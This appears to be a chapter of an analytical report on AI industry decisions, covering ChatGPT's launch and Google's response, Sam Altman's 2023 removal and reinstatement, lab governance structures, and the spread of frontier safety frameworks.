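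All three kinds of source underreport momentum and imitation, because habit seldom makes news and few companies admit to copying. Analysts can partly correct for this with evidence not produced to persuade, such as release dates, old versions of policies, job advertisements and passages that match a competitor's text. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose a more formal method for identifying whether the outlook of the market, the state or a profession lies behind a company's decisions about its models' values. One version counts phrases that suggest a particular outlook, such as "return on investment" for a corporate one, in policy statements, records of decisions, media releases and leaders' communications. The counts are easy to repeat and compare, but in public documents they measure how a company wants to sound.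 Sarkar and Faik also describe a slower approach that uses interviews and direct observation, which is more likely to reveal a policy that staff cite in public but ignore at work.

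## The release of ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a language model. The company called it a "research preview" and expected little from it, but a million people signed up within five days. Google and Anthropic had already built chatbots but had not released them to the public. Google changed course within weeks, although its technology was much the same as when it had chosen to hold its chatbot back a few months earlier.

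### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google's best-known chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of an engineer named Daniel De Freitas. By 2020 it was called Meena and had been trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI principles. Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced these principles in 2018, the year employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

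Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design used in almost all large language models, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Pichai showed recorded conversations with it at Google's annual conference in May 2021. Later that year he personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay at Google but would not promise them a public release, and they left to found their own chatbot company. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, says Google dropped the plan because his claim that the program was sentient had started a controversy inside the company.

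Google had plenty of reasons to be cautious about chatbots. Users had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in 2016, and Google's own AI research had led to several public disputes. Chatbots also fit poorly with Google's main business, because a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. Grant and Metz, who reported on Google's alarm in December 2022, put digital advertising at more than 80 percent of the company's revenue.

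### Anthropic waits and OpenAI hurries

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and kept it for safety research, according to a Reuters article in Daily Sabah. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), he compares the choice to the game of that name. By this account, Anthropic cooperated, accepted some disadvantage, and hoped that other labs would cooperate too.

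Amodei is explaining his own decision years later, in a way that reflects well on his company. A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic was a young research company with nothing on sale, so it kept its models in the laboratory by default. His account would be better supported if messages from 2022 showed staff proposing a release and Amodei turning it down. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT. That fits his account well, since there was no longer a race to prevent, but it also fits an ordinary wish to keep up.

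OpenAI, meanwhile, was preparing a much stronger model, GPT-4, for early 2023, along with some chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November its executives gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reported that some executives feared a rival would upstage them and also wanted feedback for improving the next model. The Reuters article identifies the rival as Anthropic, citing four people who said that rumours of its chatbot had prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order the release.

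OpenAI employees who spoke on the record put more emphasis on an internal debate. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), they recall that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. John Schulman, a co-founder, had the deciding vote, and he and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Both explanations can be true, but employees speaking for their company have a reason to emphasize its principles over its fear of a competitor, and the two anonymous accounts, published three years apart, both describe that fear.

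If the Reuters account is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot helped start the race it was meant to prevent. OpenAI could hear that Anthropic had a chatbot but had no way of knowing that Anthropic planned to hold it back, because from outside, a lab withholding a model looks much like one about to launch it. Cooperation is difficult in a prisoner's dilemma even when both players know the rules, and here OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic was cooperating.

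The imitation model poorly explains OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot in 2022 to little interest, and in November it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism. A lab that imitated its peers would have waited. OpenAI was responding to what it thought a competitor would do next, as a strategic lab would.

### What OpenAI expected

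Whether or not the release was strategic, OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. In an internal poll, most guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Verge reports that colleagues dismissed a guess of one million as wildly optimistic, but in an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess was 100,000. Roose reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Schulman said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that he had expected a following, but nothing on this scale. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, said he would not have released it just before a holiday week if he had known.

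The release could still have been calculated, even though these forecasts rule out the popular story that OpenAI planned to upend the industry. OpenAI already had most of the software, expected a small audience and stood to gain useful feedback and a head start on Anthropic. An inexpensive experiment with those prospects was a sensible bet even if nobody foresaw how successful it would be. There is some tension between fearing that a rival would be first and expecting hardly anyone to care, but the executives who feared a rival were not necessarily the people who guessed low in the poll.

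The low forecast also mattered for safety. OpenAI's staff spent much of the final two weeks on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Two weeks may be reasonable for a demonstration with 50,000 users but looks short for a product with 30 million. According to the account Willison quotes, many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. A lab that scales its safety checks to the expected size of a release will do too little whenever the release is unexpectedly successful. The momentum model explains this aspect of the launch better than strategy does.

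### Google's code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in December. Pichai redirected the work of many teams, and Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to new AI products. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left daily management in 2019, returned at Pichai's invitation to review the plans. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

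On 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google said it would use outside feedback and its own tests to make sure answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". But in Google's own promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value, as ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* noted. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake or to the impression that Google had fallen behind Microsoft. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

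### Why Google waited

Google's wait is weaker evidence for the momentum model than it first appears. Google had written principles and people to apply them, and its leaders cited those principles when they turned Meena down. But Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports, citing two employees, that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, some sensitive subjects such as biometrics, and the products and deals of Google's cloud business. Pichai also knew about LaMDA and discussed its future with its makers. He declined to promise a release, and he was able to speed up the reviews a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the review process did not bind him.

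Routine explains more about the form of the response. Allison argued that an organization can do on short notice only what it has rehearsed. Bard fits this closely, because Google answered ChatGPT with a chatbot it had been refining for years. Google also organized much of the new work around its usual May conference. A former employee told Bloomberg that, before the code red, engineers had trouble getting access to Google's most advanced models and tested ideas on other companies' models first. Such difficulties probably slowed product development even when nobody had decided against a product.

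Internal politics explains less than the number of public quarrels suggests. Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021. (Google disputes that it fired Gebru.) If their faction had been blocking the chatbot's release, Google should have released it soon after they left, but it waited another two years. The strongest advocates of a release also left, in late 2021, and Google released a chatbot without them. The balance between the factions did change later, but in response to an outside event, the release of ChatGPT.

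The strategy model can explain both Google's wait and its reversal without a change in its goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search earns Google 100 units while no company offers a good chatbot. If Google releases one first, it loses 10 units from advertising and 8 from damage to its reputation, and gains 5 from new uses. That leaves 87, so it should wait. Now suppose a rival has released one. If Google does nothing, it loses 20 units as people leave search, which leaves 80. If it releases its own, it keeps those people, still loses 10 from advertising and gains 5 from new uses, but loses only 3 from damage to its reputation because the public has got used to chatbots making mistakes. That leaves 92, so Google should release.

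Executives' statements at the time fit this calculation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT's release that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

But a company that looks ahead should also have expected a rival to release a chatbot eventually, particularly after two of its own engineers left to build one. Google could have held LaMDA back and still had a finished product ready, but it took an emergency to get one finished. Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, said that Google had "messed up" by investing too little in the technology after its researchers published the transformer paper, and had been "too scared to bring it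 to people because chatbots say dumb things". A strategic company might reasonably weigh that risk. The underinvestment, as Brin describes it, came from not taking the technology seriously enough, which is the kind of failure of attention that March and Simon described.

Pichai has been less critical of the company. At a conference in autumn 2025, he said that Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The New York Times's description of Google's plans gives his account limited support. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, executives reviewed products for the May conference, including an image generator and a new version of an app for testing prototypes. The newspaper's list, which was incomplete, did not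 include a chatbot for the general public.

Goldman's article is mainly about a reversal of roles. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3 model, and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The two companies have very different histories and procedures, but they reacted in much the same way to a threat to their main product, which suggests that the situation mattered more than either company's routines.

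### Was Bard an imitation?

Google already had the idea of a chatbot, but it followed OpenAI in releasing one that still made frequent mistakes. The AI Corner's *Sundar Pichai's 10-move restructuring playbook* quotes Pichai as later saying that people "were adopting these technologies faster than we had expected". Google was learning from a competitor, but on better evidence than in rational herding, because it could see the result of OpenAI's choice, with millions of people using ChatGPT despite its errors.

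The best evidence for imitation is that Google seemed unsure what Bard was for. At a March 2023 staff meeting reported by Fortune (2023), an employee asked why search should be the first big use of a technology that was bad at facts. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, replied that "Bard is not search" and called it a creative companion. That answer is odd if Google built Bard to defend search, and a company copying a fashionable product might well struggle to explain its purpose. However, Krawczyk admitted that Google could not stop people from using Bard like a search engine. Keeping an unreliable chatbot on a separate page let Google compete for those users without exposing its main product to the chatbot's errors or its effect on advertising.

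Imitation is more convincing as an explanation of the timing. Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event, with an error in the demonstration. This did little to protect search revenue that month, but it showed investors and staff that Google had a chatbot too. Search revenue explains why Google had to respond, but Google probably hurried in February partly because it needed to look like a leading AI company.

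### What changed in safety review

A presentation seen by The New York Times described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pressed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Product teams would do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. For chatbot search, accuracy, safety and preventing misinformation remained priorities. For other products, Google set a lower bar, aiming to limit problems such as hate and toxicity rather than prevent them.

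In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary, according to a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. She said products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Employees also said leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

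Staff who tested Bard before its release found that its advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added risks to it and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both the reviewers objected and could not stop the launch. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

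Google kept its AI principles but changed the speed of review and the standard for passing it. Meyer and Rowan would recognize this gap between formal principles and practice, but here managers appear to have widened it on purpose because meeting the old standard had become a burden. Google also became less open about its research. Dean told researchers in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

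### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023 Pichai merged Google's two main AI laboratories. Google Brain had started inside the company and developed the transformer. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and for predicting the shapes of proteins. Each had been developing its own large language models. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, led the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist.

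Google could tolerate duplicated work while it thought it was ahead. Once it had to catch up, having two teams compete for the same chips and researchers became a much bigger problem, so the strategy model explains the timing well. It is less useful for explaining who would run the merged lab. DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, without success, and the merger tied them more closely to its products. It also gave Hassabis authority over the staff of a rival laboratory. Pichai had the power to impose these terms, and there is little public evidence of what either side asked for, so although the outcome looks like a bargain, it may not have been negotiated.

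## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

Pichai could impose a merger on Google's two laboratories because neither could overrule him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered to a nonprofit board that had the legal power to dismiss him, and it did so on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

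### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft became the largest investor, with a minority stake and no seat on the board. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits humanity. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors left during 2023, and six remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

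*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three outsiders signed the decision on Thursday 16 November. They told Altman on a video call the next day, minutes before the public announcement, and gave Microsoft almost no notice. In the announcement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*, the directors accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that afternoon.

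Investors soon pressed for Altman's return. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. They also considered handing the company to a competitor. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic's leaders joined a call about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks were very short. On Sunday Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati planned to rehire them, but that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

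Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft, and offered jobs there to the rest of OpenAI's staff. On Monday 20 November, nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Counts of the signatures range from 745 to just over 750, out of about 770 employees. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and apologized publicly for his part in the dismissal. Shear, the board's choice of chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

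The crisis also endangered a purchase of employees' shares that the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The purchase went ahead after Altman came back.

The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Its other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the old majority to stay.

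### The case against Altman

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". By this account, the board was entitled to dismiss him but not obliged to. OpenAI released no written report, and Altman rejoined the board when the company published the summary.

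Former directors have since been more specific. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. McCauley testified that the directors had heard repeated complaints from senior staff and had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

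In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described how the directors built their case. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying to executives and setting them against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the board's discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since come to see secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

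One of those secondhand stories concerned OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The memo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever said in 2025 that he did not know whether that model had gone through the review. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". The directors' complaint was therefore mostly about whether they could believe Altman, and it involved safety because they depended on him and his executives to learn how the company tested its models.

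Much of this evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had lied. The testimony was under oath, but Musk's lawyers chose much of it to make Altman look bad.

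### Who wanted what

Public evidence about the players, their aims and their means is better for November 2023 than for almost any other decision at a lab.

| Player | Aim | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley | A chief executive the board could trust and oversee | Two of the four votes |
| D'Angelo | The same, then a settlement | A vote, and direct talks with Altman and Nadella |
| Sutskever | Altman's dismissal, then keeping OpenAI together | The fourth vote, the memo, his standing among researchers |
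| Murati | Better management, then keeping the staff | Her documents, the interim post, the staff's trust |
| Altman | His job, and the departure of the directors who had dismissed him | Support from staff, investors and Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Continued use of OpenAI's technology and people | Money, computers and job offers |
| Employees | Their colleagues, work and shares, with some worried about safety | The ability to leave together |

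The dismissal fits the model very closely. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors then left for unrelated reasons, which made a majority of four possible for the first time. Altman's alleged habits had not suddenly got worse, so the change in the board's membership explains the timing better than his behaviour does. If one of the four had voted differently, the dismissal would have failed.

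Allison's rule that people's positions follow from their posts explains these events less well. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and signed the letter against it within four days, while remaining both a director and chief scientist. A few weeks before the dismissal, he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that he thought praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. Murati supplied much of the case against Altman and then worked for his return. On the Sunday night, she texted him that the board's position was "very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo it. Toner testified that only Murati could make the decision legitimate to the staff, but that she refused to defend it and "didn't realize that she was the wind." A kinder explanation is that Murati had wanted Altman to manage better and had never asked for his dismissal. Field reported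 that she had already sent Altman a list of complaints in September 2022, including "constant panic around our projects".

At first, the settlement was one that no player had chosen. The board had wanted Altman out. Altman had insisted that every director who supported his removal resign, but D'Angelo stayed and Altman lost his own seat. Microsoft had also tried to get a seat. But the investigation and Altman's absence from the board, both concessions to the old board, ended within four months, so by the following spring the result looked more like a victory for him than a bargain.

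The board had to negotiate because both of Bendor and Hammond's conditions for bargaining were met. Altman had an outside ally in Microsoft, and the executives knew things about the company that the directors did not.

### A board acting on its mission

A defender of the board could explain the dismissal without appealing to factions. On this account, the directors replaced Altman because they had concluded that they could not oversee the person carrying out the mission the nonprofit existed to serve. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The board's announcement also linked the change of leadership to the mission, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman*.

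What the directors did afterwards is better evidence, because announcements always mention the mission. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission, as Sutskever recalled. Directors trying to protect the company's value would not have thought so. A merger with Anthropic makes sense on the same reasoning, since it could have put the technology in the hands of people the directors trusted more. (Sutskever opposed the merger and said the others were much more open to it.)

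The directors could have calculated correctly and still lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, leaving Altman in place at 5, and a failed dismissal at 2. If *p* is the chance that the dismissal lasts, it is worth trying when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5, or *p* > 3/8. A 40% chance of success would therefore have been enough to justify dismissing him, even though the dismissal would probably fail.

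But a strategic board would have tried to raise *p*, and this one did little. The directors had an obvious reason to keep the plan secret from Altman, and he might have learned of it if they had warned Microsoft or sounded out the staff. That reason no longer applied after the public announcement, but the directors still gave employees no documented example of dishonesty. They appointed an interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The strategy model explains the directors' aim, but it explains their methods much less well, particularly their failure to anticipate how others would respond.

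### Staff and investors on the existing course

The case for momentum starts with commitments OpenAI had already made. Its products had customers, Microsoft had promised it money and computing power, and employees expected to sell shares within weeks. Murati's 2022 memo described a company whose most cited goal was $100 million in revenue. A new chief executive who wanted to slow down would have upset arrangements that thousands of people and several large companies relied on, whatever the bylaws said. On this account, the five days briefly interrupted a course that investors and staff had settled on before November.

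This explanation predicts the result correctly, but it doesn't identify a routine that produced it. OpenAI had no procedure for reinstating a dismissed chief executive, and its staff had no established way of organizing a mass resignation. The share sale mattered because it gave many people an incentive to want Altman back, not because it was part of a routine. Momentum does explain why so little changed afterwards. The sale closed, Microsoft kept supplying computers, and the company kept releasing products.

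The letter is also a poor measure of how employees felt about Altman. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever denied worrying about his shares. Money probably influenced others, but nobody has shown how many.

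As more employees signed the letter, the others also had more reason to sign. An employee who expected everyone else to leave had little reason to stay at an empty company, even one who thought the directors were right. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman than the first few, just as the choices of later labs in a cascade are weak evidence of what their own trials showed.

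### Formal authority and actual power

The directors had the legal right to decide who ran OpenAI, but they did not have enough power to make their decision last. That required researchers who would keep working, a partner that would keep supplying computers, and a chief executive willing to carry on without Altman, and any of them could refuse without breaking a rule.

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but its offer made the refusal much more credible and could leave the board's vote with almost no effect. Without the offer, employees who quit would have scattered among competitors, which also worried Murati. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk. A new group at Microsoft gave the staff somewhere to go together, with the same leaders and plenty of computing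 power.

The directors' formal authority still gave them some leverage. Nobody could remove them, so their opponents had to persuade them to resign, and the directors used this to secure an investigation and a seat for D'Angelo. McCauley's testimony points to a different weakness, which existed long before the crisis. The board's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. Directors could not use their right to stop an unsafe release if they didn't know about the release.

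The staff's power was also of little use except for bringing Altman back, because it depended on almost everyone wanting the same thing at once. Campbell testified that OpenAI became more focused on products during her time there, and by the end of 2024 the company had dissolved both the team that studied readiness for advanced AI and the team that worked on keeping it under human control. No comparable revolt followed, and none saved the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

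### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. It owns about 22.5 percent of the shares, Microsoft owns 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest.

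In a repeat of 2023, the foundation's directors would therefore still have the formal authority to force out a chief executive, but they might be less willing to use it. An OpenAI lawyer put the foundation's stake at $200 billion during the trial, so a crisis that cut the company's value by a quarter would cost the foundation about $50 billion that it could otherwise spend on its mission. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up too much in the restructuring without properly valuing what it received. But compensating it with a larger stake would have given the directors even more to lose from a fight.

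Many of the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation did not bring an outside perspective. The staff's ability to leave is largely unchanged. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so a single partner would find it harder to hire them all in a weekend, but more well-funded competitors could now hire them.

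### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a more elaborate arrangement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it, based on the company's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The share pays them nothing and never expires. Four of the five seats were filled in October, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

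The seven co-founders control another special share through a holding company. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Public shareholders split the other 49.9 percent and generally cannot change an outcome. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares.

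If the directors elected by the trust lost confidence in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and dismissed him, the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to replace those directors in an ordinary election. This protects the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, a similar alliance of leaders and staff beat the board even though it had no formal right to overrule it. At Anthropic the alliance would also have legal means, so the trust would be strongest when founders and staff disagreed.

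The founders might also disagree, as Sutskever and Brockman did. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A disagreement among the founders could then give decisive influence to the public shareholders, who normally have almost none, though not over the directors chosen by the trust.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough of them leave. This provision matters for a gradual change of leadership, but it would hardly affect a crisis like OpenAI's, which was over in five days.

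Non-voting shares wouldn't stop Amazon or Google from doing what Microsoft did, because Microsoft's power came from the jobs and computers it could offer. Other suppliers have gained a financial interest in Anthropic too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Anthropic's trustees, who are further from the company's daily work than its directors, would need a better source of information than OpenAI's board had in 2023, when it relied heavily on screenshots from one executive.

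## The spread of frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Such a framework sets out in advance what safety tests must show, which helps directors who learn about the tests only from the executives they oversee. By March 2025 eleven other companies had published frameworks, and the texts have a lot in common. Of all the decisions made in the AI industry, these are the ones the imitation model is most likely to explain.

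### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, METR asked developers to specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for their current protections, what those protections were, which tests would give early warning, whether they would pause if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check.

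One of METR's examples was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company, if it could not reliably stop users from getting that help. If it could not prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would also have to avoid building more models with such abilities until its security improved. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. But the proposal allowed a cautious developer to continue if less cautious rivals posed a greater threat, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

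Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's own models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic said METR's work had inspired the policy, and hoped that wide adoption of such policies would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to solve safety problems so that they could keep developing models.

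OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May, the summit's first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

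The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Besides the first three, they came from Magic (an American startup that builds coding models), Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Cohere in Canada, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. That November, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted "at least 12", more than double the number at the start of the year.

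The number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve in spring 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Mistral in France or at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). But the existing frameworks have kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them since February 2026.

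### What the texts share

METR updated its comparison in December 2025. It checked each framework for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
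| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The table makes the frameworks look more uniform than they are. METR took the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to have all of them. The other nine companies have 62 of a possible 81, or 77 percent, which is still high. Seven entries changed between March and December. Four of them concern Cohere, Nvidia and Meta, for which METR lists no revised text, so METR probably interpreted the same text differently.

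Companies most often left out the parts that could put them at a disadvantage. All twelve frameworks include a promise to update the policy, which commits a company to almost nothing, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

Cohere and Nvidia depart furthest from the pattern. Cohere sells to businesses, and its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere explicitly sets aside nuclear risks and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on them is immature. Nvidia lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and its risk categories depend on a model's purpose and autonomy. xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores than the others do.

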